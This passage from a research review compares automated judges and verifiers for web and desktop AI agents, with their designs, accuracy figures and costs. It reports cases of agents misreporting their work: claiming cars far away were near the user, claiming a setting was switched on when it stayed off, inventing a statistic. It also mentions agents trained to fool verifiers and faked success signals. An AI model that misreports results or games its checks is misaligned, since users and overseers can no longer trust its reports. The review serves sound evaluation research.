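*Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still used this evaluator, with GPT-4o and the last 15 screenshots, to allow comparison with earlier results. Some of those results may be too high. OpenAI's Operator agent had a success rate of 68.6% on *Emergence WebVoyager*, a revision of the benchmark with clearer rules for tasks and annotation, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. The revision changed more than the scoring, so the judge may explain only part of the gap.

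### WebJudge

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, also doubted the high scores on WebVoyager. They built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge six agents. Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%, and the other four on about 30%. The WebVoyager scores were high partly because its tasks were easy. A basic agent that only searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

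False claims in the agents' final answers were another part. One agent had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. It listed cars in Wisconsin and California and told the user they were near Kentwood. The WebVoyager evaluator often accepted answers like this, so Xue and colleagues designed a judge, WebJudge, that doesn't use the final answer. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the key points in the request, such as the location and the minimum rating of a restaurant.
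2. A model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score at least 3.
3. A model reads the request, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of the agent's actions, and gives a verdict.

With o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts and the WebVoyager evaluator on 78.7%. A judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed on about 61%. WebJudge's selection of screenshots was most useful for long runs. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots, and the WebVoyager evaluator agreed with people much less often as Operator's runs grew longer. WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

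A judge that ignores the final answer can pass an agent that finds the right page but tells the user the wrong thing. WebJudge can also be too strict about method. Its instructions require an agent asked for the "cheapest" item to use the site's sort function, so WebJudge may fail an agent that compares the prices itself.

This strictness shows in WebJudge's results on the expert-labelled web attempts collected by Lù and colleagues. With o4-mini, WebJudge had a precision of 82.0%, while none of the original 12 judges had a precision above 70%. But it recognised only 47.8% of the successes, fewer than the official rules did. With GPT-4o, it recognised 71.2% of the successes at a precision of 73.7%.

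### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft published the Universal Verifier, which reads both the final answer and the screenshots but gives the screenshots priority. Its main steps are:

1. A model writes a rubric from the request alone. In early versions, one call wrote and scored the rubric together, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
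2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. For each criterion, the system selects the most relevant screenshots, and a model extracts the evidence from them.
4. A model decides which conditional criteria apply and whether the rubric's assumptions match what the websites showed.
5. A model scores the criteria again using the visual evidence, having first scored them from the agent's text and actions alone.
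6. A model looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate.
7. A separate call decides whether the user got what they wanted.

Scoring screenshots separately for each criterion helps the verifier keep evidence from every stage of a task. For example, one user wanted an agent to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The magazine articles appear early in the run and the checkout page at the end, so a judge that read only the last few screenshots couldn't tell whether the agent had chosen the right product.

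Scoring the rubric twice helps expose invented facts. In one case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%. The claim looked plausible in the text record, but the figure in the abstract the agent had opened was 2.8%.

This thoroughness requires more model calls. The verifier needed 65 for one run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, while the WebVoyager evaluator needs one.

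#### Process and outcome

The process score counts only the criteria that apply:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on those criteria

For example, a user asked what a window seat would cost on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, and asked to be told if there were no flights on the chosen dates. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for checking that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its process score was 10/13, or 77%. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion wouldn't have applied, and the same work would have scored 9/9.

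The outcome is a separate verdict because an agent can get full marks for process and still fail the task, as in the login wall case. A single score would either credit the agent with something it hadn't achieved or penalise it for an obstacle it couldn't control.

### How accurate is the Universal Verifier?

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. The table compares the verifier's verdicts on the outcome with the human labels.

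| Judge and model | False acceptances (140 / 106 attempts) | False rejections (140 / 106 attempts) | Kappa (140 / 106 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

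The Universal Verifier accepted far fewer failed attempts than the other judges, but rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. With a newer model, the older judges made fewer false acceptances and more false rejections on both sets, and WebJudge's kappa on the 140 attempts fell.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes mainly from its design. Its results with older models support this. On the 140 attempts, the verifier had a kappa of 0.53 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.31 for the WebVoyager evaluator. With o4-mini, it had a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge.

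However, the lead researcher also used the 140 attempts to measure each new version of the verifier during development. The annotators followed the same definition of success that the researcher had built into the verifier. The older judges had neither advantage, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

#### Labels that changed after people saw the verdict

The labels for the 106 attempts have a different problem, because annotators who had first judged each attempt on their own could change their minds after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. The table uses the later labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the attempts labeled as successes.

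The published rates imply that the verifier passed about 15 of the 106 attempts. The annotators at first considered about 29 successful, including 11 of those 15. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they considered only about 17 successful, again including 11 of the verifier's 15 passes. Agreement improved because the annotators revised their labels towards the verifier's verdicts.

Some of these changes corrected real mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It applied the right filters, and an annotator thought it had succeeded, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same results. But people may defer to a detailed explanation even when it is wrong. The researchers could have tested this by showing some annotators deliberately wrong verdicts.

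Rosset and colleagues say the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but this holds only for the labels annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdicts. Before that, the annotators' agreement with each other (kappa 0.57) was well above the verifier's agreement with them (0.39).

The low false acceptance rate is more robust, at 5% against the original labels. But a low rate doesn't guarantee that most passes are correct. The rates in the table, applied to about 17 successes and 89 failures, imply roughly 12 correct passes and 7 wrong ones. More than a third of the verifier's passes would be wrong because this agent failed so often.

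### Does a more elaborate judge work better?

A larger test on phone tasks found little benefit from elaborate designs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge designs, with five models each, on 931 human-labeled attempts in 68 Android apps. The paper's own simple judge reads the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots in one call. With Gemini 3 Flash, it matched the human labels on 90.9% of attempts, the best result in the study. With every model, the simple judge was within 1.2 percentage points of the best design.

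Breaking a task into parts sometimes made the results worse. One design lists a task's sub-goals and looks for each in the screenshots. With GPT-5-mini, it missed 36% of the successful attempts, while the simple judge missed 5%. Changing the model could raise or lower the same design's score by 5.6 to 10.5 points.

Short runs may explain some of the difference from Microsoft's findings. Almost 99% of the phone attempts fitted within the simple judge's limit of 48 screenshots, so it rarely had to leave any out. The desktop recordings in *AgentHorizon* (2026) are harder to judge, with a median of 121 steps. Its developers created near misses by recording people doing two related tasks and then swapping the instructions.

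*EVIDENT* (2026) tests whether agents base their answers on evidence they have found. Its judge agreed with people 89–97% of the time when a model first extracted the relevant evidence, and 58–72% when the judge worked directly from screenshots. The improvement appeared in both short and long runs, so length doesn't fully explain it. Extraction may help more here because the judge has to decide what supports an answer as well as whether the agent finished the task.

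Other recent judges also rarely accept failed attempts. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, the default judge, a Claude Sonnet model, passed only 2 of 56 failed attempts. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), annotators relabeled 960 attempts in 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 attempts the judge had accepted, 475 were complete successes and 5 were partial successes. Of the 480 it had rejected, 25 (5.2%) were complete successes. This percentage is a share of rejected attempts, so it isn't comparable with the Universal Verifier's 31%, which is a share of successful attempts.

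### Can an AI agent design the judge?

The Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which a researcher developed over three weeks and 32 experiments. Rosset and colleagues then removed the prompts and asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to write new ones that raised kappa without increasing false acceptances. The agent kept the code and received the researcher's general principles.

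The agent finished in about a day and reached a kappa of about 0.55, while the researcher had reached about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, although the ratio of the two kappas is closer to 80%. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual errors. The researcher was better at finding general principles, such as separating minor complaints from serious failures.

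When the agent started from the researcher's finished prompts, it found further improvements. The most useful was a code change that showed the rubric score to the model deciding the outcome. If the score was at least 95%, that model had to identify a specific serious problem before it could mark the attempt as a failure.

Random variation made the agent's progress hard to measure. With identical prompts, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71. The agent discarded one set of changes because kappa had fallen, then found that the earlier score had been high by chance. It later reapplied the changes and kept them.

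### Common mistakes

Language model judges and people both tend to fill gaps in the evidence with what seems likely. In one Online-Mind2Web task, an agent listed the services available at several UPS locations. An annotator gave it credit because the services sounded normal for UPS, and only later noticed that no screenshot showed them. A language model judge that relies on the agent's account can make the same mistake.

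Judges can also miss the moment when the agent succeeded. Wang and colleagues examined 48 attempts that nearly every judge design got wrong when using GPT-5-mini. The most common cause, in 12 cases, was relying too much on the last screenshot. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks on Windows, reports false rejections when an agent reaches the right state and then minimises the window. More screenshots help only if they are large enough for the judge to read. At about the same cost, 16 larger screenshots gave better results than 192 tiny ones.

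Some judges score agents on requirements the user never gave. A user asked Rosset and colleagues' agent to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

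Judges can also make the opposite mistake and accept a result that only looks right. In Wang and colleagues' study, judges using the model Qwen2.5-VL often overlooked conditions, such as a car park having to be the "nearest", or accepted a partly finished task. Of the 78 attempts that nearly all these judges got wrong, 71 were false acceptances. For judges using GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such attempts were false rejections, so changing the model can change which kind of error is more common as well as the number of errors.

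Some facts don't appear in the record. An agent may change a setting without any visible effect on the screen, so a judge may reject a successful run. In *WindowsWorld*, judges also accepted failed runs when the list of actions suggested success and another window covered the part of the screen that showed the failure. A better prompt can make a judge more cautious about such cases but can't supply the missing evidence.

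### Can a judge verify one clear criterion?

Rubrics are supposed to make judging easier by replacing one broad question with several narrow ones. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (June 2026) tested how well models answer the narrow questions. They collected 2,458 items, each with an agent's output, one criterion and a human label. In 1,615 items, the output is a research report averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other 843, it is the record of a coding agent's work, averaging 49,400 tokens.

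A judge can misapply even a simple criterion. In one example, an agent had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or keys, and never to mention this rule. When a user asked for a payment key, the agent refused but quoted the rule as its reason. The judge had to check whether the agent had avoided quoting its hidden instructions, but passed it for protecting the key, which was a different requirement.

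The agents met 83% of the coding criteria, so a judge could get a high score by passing everything. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues averaged the share of met criteria that the judge passed and the share of unmet criteria that it failed. On this measure, a judge that passes every criterion gets a score of 50.

| | Best model | Score | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 94.5 |
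| Coding records | GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |

The best of the 18 models were therefore about as accurate as individual groups of annotators, although a different model was best on each kind of material. The test was easier than many real ones in one respect, because people had written the criteria and Peng and colleagues had removed those that were ambiguous or impossible to verify from the record. A judge that writes its own rubric can also make mistakes in the rubric.

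The two main kinds of remaining error were accepting partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with coding records and too lenient with research reports. The three leading models made mostly different mistakes. On average, 16.1% of their errors on reports and 20.6% on coding records overlapped.

Asking a model about several criteria in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. Every model tested did worse with four or five coding criteria per call, often by more than 10 points. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. Telling models to be strict also had unpredictable effects. On coding records, it raised the score of the small model Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of the stronger Kimi K2.6 by 9.2.

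Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict helped, mainly with coding records. Most of the improvement came from the first three to five votes. Further votes added little, because voting removes random errors but not the ones a model makes every time.

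## Does it help if the verifier can inspect the environment itself?

A model judge is usually more accurate when it can open files, query settings and explore the software after the agent has stopped. The gain depends on whether it looks in the right places. Inspection also takes more work than reading a record, and it can change the evidence.

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) named this kind of verifier in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They had three coding agents attempt 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images to a certain folder at a certain resolution. Three experts judged every requirement and then debated until they agreed. For the agent OpenHands, a judge that could find and read the files in the agent's workspace matched the experts on about 90% of requirements. An ordinary model judge matched them on 60% without the trajectory and 71% with it. Both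 kinds of judge cost about $30 to run, compared with an estimated $1,300 for the experts' time. Some additions made the judge worse. For example, when it could consult its earlier verdicts, one mistake led to others.

### A setting that no screenshot shows

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to desktops and phones with a verifier called VAGEN. In one of its cases, a user asks an agent to turn on "Do Not Disturb" in Ubuntu. The agent opens the notification panel, where the switch is off, and tries to click it. The panel closes and the next screenshot shows only the desktop, so there is no way to tell from the screenshots whether the click worked. The agent then reports that it has turned the setting on.

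VAGEN works in up to three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

1. It reads the request, the last screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. A separate model call writes the summary and leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes.
2. If the result is still unclear, it opens earlier screenshots from the steps that seem relevant.
3. If those don't settle it, it probes the environment by running shell commands or Python code, or by clicking through the interface as a user would. On phones it can only use the interface.

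It then gives a verdict of success or failure with low, medium or high confidence.

In the "Do Not Disturb" case, the earlier screenshots showed the switch before the click but not after it. VAGEN took a new screenshot and found a software-update notification on the desktop, a sign that notifications were still on. It opened the wrong menu, closed it, then found the right panel and saw that the switch was still off. After running shell commands to confirm this, it judged with high confidence that the attempt had failed.

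### Is checking easier than doing?

Cui and colleagues argue that many tasks are easier to verify than to solve. To buy a book, an agent has to open a shop, search, place an order and pay, while a verifier only has to look at the order page. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of 361 OSWorld tasks as an agent but judged 83.1% of the attempts correctly as a verifier. Verifying took an average of 17.4 steps, compared with 28.5 for attempting the task.

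These percentages aren't comparable, because it's much easier to get a yes-or-no judgment right by chance than to complete a task by chance. An agent clicking at random will complete almost no tasks, but a verifier can be right half the time by flipping a coin. In this test, a verifier that passed every attempt would have been right 55.9% of the time, because the benchmark counted that share of attempts as successful. An accuracy of 83.1% is well above that, but the 27-point gap doesn't measure how much easier it is to check a task than to do it.

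The failed attempts are more informative because they show whether the model can recognise failure on tasks it has just failed itself. About 125 attempts failed according to human labels, and the published rates imply that VAGEN rejected about 111 of them, so the model could usually recognise its own failures.

Some tasks don't have this property. AJ-Bench, a benchmark for verifiers by Shi and colleagues, includes one in which an agent had to fix a bug in VoteNet, a program that detects objects in 3D scans. One layer of the neural network had the wrong input size, but the agent changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file but focused mostly on the agent's change. It never examined the faulty layer, and its verdict was wrong. Without a test to run, the judge had to find the bug on its own, which was most of the original task.

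### VAGEN's accuracy, cost and use in training

Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with seven other verifiers, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows results for VAGEN, ProRe (another interactive verifier), and the strongest judge that only reads the record.

| Verifier | Evidence | Agreement with OSWorld's checkers | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullTrajEval | All actions and the last 15 screenshots | 78.1% | 84.7% |
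| ProRe | Mainly probes of the environment | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| VAGEN | Trajectory first, then probes if needed | 83.1% | 92.9% |

To produce the human labels, annotators examined every attempt that OSWorld's checkers had passed and found no errors. Two annotators then reviewed the roughly 159 failures and agreed that 34 had succeeded. In one, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it and saved it as "Mount Huashan.jpg". The checker accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not that name. Correcting these errors increased VAGEN's lead over the judge that read only the record from 5 points to 8.

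To see where the improvement came from, Cui and colleagues removed different groups of tools and measured VAGEN's agreement with OSWorld's checkers. Agreement fell from 83.1% to 78.5% when VAGEN couldn't interact with the environment at all. It was 79.4% when VAGEN could use the shell and Python but couldn't operate the interface, and 82.0% when it could operate the interface but couldn't use the shell or Python, so most of the benefit came from looking through menus and windows rather than from running commands. Agreement also fell, to 80.5%, when VAGEN couldn't open earlier screenshots.

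VAGEN used about 12 screenshots and 17 steps per attempt, while a simpler judge used 14 screenshots in a single call. ProRe needed about 25 steps and 24 screenshots. It has a model plan its probes without seeing the trajectory or the environment, and Cui and colleagues found that this model sometimes invents irrelevant checks.

Developers can also use a verifier to choose among several attempts at the same task. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, the verifier is right with probability a, and the developer picks at random from the attempts it passes. With many attempts, the chance that the chosen one is a success approaches:

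p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a))

Under the formula, a verifier that is right 85% of the time raises an agent's success rate from 22.4% to 62%, and one that is right 93% of the time raises it to 79%. Real gains are smaller because the formula assumes that every task is equally hard, while real agents never solve some tasks however often they try. In the experiments, choosing among five attempts with VAGEN worked as well as choosing among eight with the other verifiers.

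Reinforcement learning with rewards from VAGEN raised a small agent's success rate on OSWorld from 22.4% to 34.3%. ProRe's rewards produced a result 3.8 points lower. OSWorld's own checkers scored the agent trained with VAGEN, so it probably learned more than how to fool VAGEN. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) reports a similar success rate, 34.0%, for an agent trained with a verifier that proposes the conditions for success and then checks them with system, application and interface tools.

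### AJ-Bench

AJ-Bench tests the effect of giving a judge tools, using 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from three domains: web search, data systems and office software. The data tasks involve folders of files and Postgres databases. For data and office tasks, the system repeats the agent's recorded actions before each test to rebuild the environment as the agent left it. On search tasks, the judge can visit the pages that the agent cited. For example, an agent named films that had opened on the same day in China and the United States, and the judge opened box-office pages to confirm the dates.

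Shi and colleagues measure performance with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. The published error rates imply that a judge that passed every attempt would have averaged an F1 of about 67, because roughly half the attempts succeeded. Both models scored below that without tools and above it with them.

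Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1. That is higher than GPT-5-mini with tools and only about two points below DeepSeek with tools, so switching to a stronger model can help about as much as adding tools. Because of the cost, Shi and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3 Pro with tools. They tested four other models on part of the benchmark, and tools improved 11 of the 12 results. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on file tasks, where its score fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

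More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 72.4 at low effort to 76.0 at medium effort and then fell to 73.8 at high effort. DeepSeek did about equally well with its reasoning mode on or off. Allowing more rounds of interaction improved DeepSeek's results, mostly when the original limit was low.

The average also doesn't show how poorly DeepSeek rejected failed attempts. On file tasks, tools reduced its false rejections from 30% of successful attempts to 9%, but it still accepted 49% of failed ones, almost the same share as without tools. On database tasks, it accepted 57% of failed attempts even with tools. Most of its errors came from misreading tool output or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence, and few came from choosing the wrong tool.

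At least one of these supposed errors is debatable. An agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. It left one copy of each in place and moved the rest. The judge considered both readings of the request and accepted the agent's as defensible. The benchmark's script requires every copy to move, so it counted the judge's verdict as wrong.

### VeriCUA's rules for evidence

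AJ-Bench's judges decide how much evidence is enough. VeriCUA, the verifier from Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong, uses fixed rules to decide. It first explores the device to learn which applications, folders and databases exist, because an instruction to save a note, for example, doesn't specify where the app stores notes. It then lists the requirements and marks each as mandatory or optional.

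For each mandatory requirement, the model tries to write checks that use different sources, such as a settings query and a file search. The software around the model runs the checks, records where each result came from and rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran. The rules then determine the verdict:

- A requirement is met if one reading of stored data confirms it. The agent's own claims can't confirm anything.
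- A requirement is unmet if two separate checks refute it.
- If neither condition holds, the requirement is unknown.
- The attempt passes if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise VeriCUA abstains.

Requiring two refutations makes sense because a check can easily miss evidence that exists. If a search for a file finds nothing, the file may not exist, or the verifier may have looked in the wrong folder.

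Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on Android phones, OSWorld's desktop and ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software. All the verifiers in the table used Gemini 3 Flash. Abstentions count as fail verdicts in the accuracy columns.

| Benchmark | Model judge's accuracy | VeriCUA's accuracy | Cases VeriCUA decided | VeriCUA's accuracy on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
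| OSWorld | 73.4% | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6% | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The comparison favors VeriCUA because the model judge saw only the request and the final screenshot. Better judges that only read the record use many more screenshots, so VeriCUA's advantage over them would probably be smaller. The judge did especially poorly on ScienceBoard. The agent succeeded on only 23.7% of those tasks, so marking every attempt as a failure would have been right 76.3% of the time.

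Using a stronger model as the judge didn't close the gap with VeriCUA. On AndroidWorld, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the model judge's accuracy by 1.3 points, to 79.7%. VeriCUA's advantage was much smaller on recorded trajectories, where it can't inspect the machine. On 1,019 human-labelled recordings, it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same underlying model and 89.7% for a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. On the hardest recordings, it still led the same underlying model by 70.4% to 57.0%.

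Access to stored data mainly helped VeriCUA decide more cases. On AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of cases using only the interface and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It made three false acceptances with each set-up. VAGEN, by contrast, gained more from the interface than from commands. VeriCUA's rules may explain part of this difference, since they count what is on the screen as supporting evidence and rank stored data higher for confirmation.

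#### What abstention is worth

On OSWorld, VeriCUA decided about 282 of 361 cases and was right on about 250. The published figures imply that about 42 of the 79 cases it left undecided were successes, and that it marked only about four successes as failures. Nearly all its false rejections in the table are therefore successes it left undecided.

A developer who collects training data can discard the undecided cases, and a company that needs a verdict on every case can send them to a human reviewer. The reviewer would have to check only 79 cases, or 22% of the total, and judging them all correctly would raise overall accuracy from 79.5% to about 91%. A verifier that always gives a verdict doesn't show which cases need review.

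VeriCUA's 88.7% accuracy on the cases it decided isn't directly comparable with the model judge's 73.4%, because the judge also had to answer the hard cases. A fairer test would score both on the cases VeriCUA decided. Discarding undecided cases can also distort a training set. If VeriCUA often abstains on applications whose data it can't read, the remaining examples will contain few tasks from those applications.

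### Access without a good plan

Tools help less when the verifier doesn't know what to check. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a different system, also called VeriCUA. In one task, an agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, acting as the verifier, asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. A small model that the researchers had trained for verification looked for a single slide without notes, which would be enough to prove that the agent had failed.

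In this system, a judge decides what to check, and a separate model operates the software. Untrained judges ranging from a small model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 all agreed with the reference labels on 68–70% of cases, averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks. GPT-5.4 reached 82% on desktop tasks but only 59% on web tasks. When the researchers ran VAGEN's method on the small model, it averaged 64.0%, slightly below the 65.2% of a judge that only read screenshots. VAGEN's good results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore don't carry over to every model.

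The researchers then trained the small model through trial and error. The reward was highest for a correct verdict without probing and somewhat lower for a correct verdict after probing. The penalty for a wrong verdict was larger if the model hadn't probed. Running out of attempts without a verdict received the lowest score, which discourages the abstentions that Sun and colleagues allow. Training raised the small model's average from 69.6% to 74.1%. On desktop tasks, the trained judge agreed with the labels 74.1% of the time when it couldn't probe and 82.0% when it could probe twice.

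When the trained judge was used for rewards, the share of tasks an agent solved at least once in four attempts rose modestly, from 43.9% to 47.1%. With the untrained version of the same judge, the share was 45.7%.

A verifier can also look in the right place and still reach a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, try to prevent this with a verifier called Sauron. One model investigates and proposes claims, each with the exact location of its evidence. A separate check retrieves the evidence and tests the claim against it, and only claims that pass can support a verdict. In one episode, an agent saved a spending report with an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved during the run showed $1,832.48. Finding the mismatch required comparing the report with the trajectory.

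### Labels from the checkers under criticism

Much of this evidence is partly circular. Sun and colleagues scored VeriCUA against the benchmarks' official checkers in live tests, and Wang, Lu and colleagues did the same with their judge. These checkers are the kind of rule-based verifier that interactive verifiers are supposed to improve on. If a checker wrongly rejects an attempt, a verifier that correctly passes it is marked wrong. This scoring may also favour verifiers that read the same data as the checker. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA could read every data store that the official checker could.

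Sun and colleagues report that in about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances on OSWorld, the agent had completed the task but the checker had marked it as a failure. Correcting these labels would raise VeriCUA's overall accuracy from 79.5% to about 84.5%. But correcting only the cases where VeriCUA disagreed with the checker would bias the comparison against the model judge, because some of the judge's apparent mistakes may also have been correct.

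In AJ-Bench, people rechecked the scripts' verdicts on data and office tasks and labelled most of the search tasks. Six language models labelled the remaining search tasks by vote. If the vote was wrong, a model judge that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) shows why a record of evidence can be useful when labels are doubtful. Its verifier issues each verdict with a certificate listing the claims it checked, the procedures it ran and anything it couldn't resolve. Across 445 coding and command-line attempts, it agreed with the official labels more often than the best model judge did. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a program that violated the acceptance condition stated in the task. The verifier produced an example that anyone could run to see the violation, so a reader didn't have to trust either the verifier or the benchmark.

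Human labels provide a more independent test, and VAGEN's lead grew when they replaced the checkers' verdicts. Sanayei and colleagues used human labels for 2,586 criteria from 100 long personal-assistant episodes. They calculated F1 for detecting unmet criteria. About 30% of the criteria were unmet, so a verifier that marked every criterion as unmet would score 0.46.

| Verifier, using GPT-5.6 Sol | Evidence | F1 | Cost for 100 episodes |
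|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Environment and trajectory | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Environment | 0.92 | $388 |
| Autorubric | The agent's response | 0.65 | $76 |
| The original agent-as-a-judge | Environment and trajectory | 0.52 | $235 |

The result supports inspection, with some caveats. Autorubric didn't see the trajectory, so its low score doesn't show how well a good judge of the full record would do. The original agent-as-a-judge had access to both kinds of evidence and still did little better than marking every episode as failed. But it was built for coding tasks, and its tools may not suit a personal assistant's data. Sanayei and several colleagues work or interned at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services. The episodes also came from an internal collection.

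### The cost of looking

Sauron costs about $3 per episode, which is cheap for auditing a benchmark, but checking 10,000 training attempts would cost about $30,000. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per episode, while a checking program that a model wrote for the task used 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds. Sun and colleagues consider their verifier better suited to filtering data and assigning rewards than to situations where a user is waiting.

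Verifiers can save money by inspecting the environment only when they need to. VAGEN does this by working in stages. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained a judge that also does this, using 48–60% fewer tokens for probing than GPT-5.4 while agreeing with the labels more often. Sauron investigates related criteria together, so it can settle several of them by inspecting an account once.

### Changing what the verifier inspects

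A verifier that can use a mouse and a command line can change the state it is supposed to check. When VAGEN opened the wrong menu and pressed Escape, it did no harm, but in another situation pressing Escape could close a dialog box with unsaved work in it. A verifier might also complete the agent's task by accident, for example by clicking the "Do Not Disturb" switch to see whether it responds.

VAGEN's protection against this is fairly weak. In tests that repeat the verification several times on one machine, VAGEN is told not to change anything, and a second model reviews its actions. It was almost as accurate without these restrictions, which suggests it rarely damaged important evidence. Cui and colleagues still recommend running it in an isolated environment with limited permissions.

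VeriCUA has stricter protection when it uses code. It can only run commands from a fixed list. The software rejects arguments that could run other commands, and compares the stored data before and after each set of checks. Even reading an Android phone's clipboard changes the screen, so VeriCUA does that last.

A saved copy of the machine solves most of these problems. Sun and colleagues save the phone's state when the agent stops and can restore it in about 15 seconds, so every verifier gets the same evidence. Saving and restoring larger desktop systems takes more time and storage. Researchers can repeat the agent's actions instead, but they may not get the same result. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore tested only attempts whose outcome stayed the same across six repetitions, and AJ-Bench excludes office tasks with unstable screens. The published accuracy figures come mostly from environments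 that researchers can restore.

A verifier can log in to a real shop or airline site and look at the order page, but the site can't be restored to its state when the agent finished. The price may have changed or another person may have edited the booking, and the verifier usually has no copy of the account from before the attempt. It also needs the user's login, which gives a second AI system access to private data and perhaps the power to spend money. A view-only account would reduce that risk, if the service offers one.

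## Can models write the checks, and should checks and judges be combined?

An interactive verifier has to investigate every attempt from scratch. A program takes almost no compute to run, but a person may need hours to write it. If a model could write the program, developers would get repeatable verdicts, using little compute, on tasks that have no check yet. So far, the programs that models write are good at rejecting bad work but often reject good work too.

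### VerifierBench

In October 2026, Yin and colleagues tested how well 19 models write checks for 222 tasks from six benchmarks. The model receives the same instruction and environment as an agent attempting the task, and must write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects everything else. It can explore the environment and try its program on its own solutions, but it isn't given a reference solution or the 4,993 hidden cases used to score it.

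The valid cases are the reference solution for each task and 1,344 variants. Some variants differ only in presentation, and others do the task in another way. The invalid cases are 2,629 ordinary mistakes, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and 798 attacks, such as a fabricated sign of success. The score combines the two kinds of accuracy:

score = % of valid solutions accepted + % of invalid solutions rejected − 100

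A program that gives the same answer every time scores 0, and one that is always right scores 100. The models' scores ranged from 10.6 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini to 62.1 for GPT-6-astra. Their programs accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, but the gap depended on what the program had to check.

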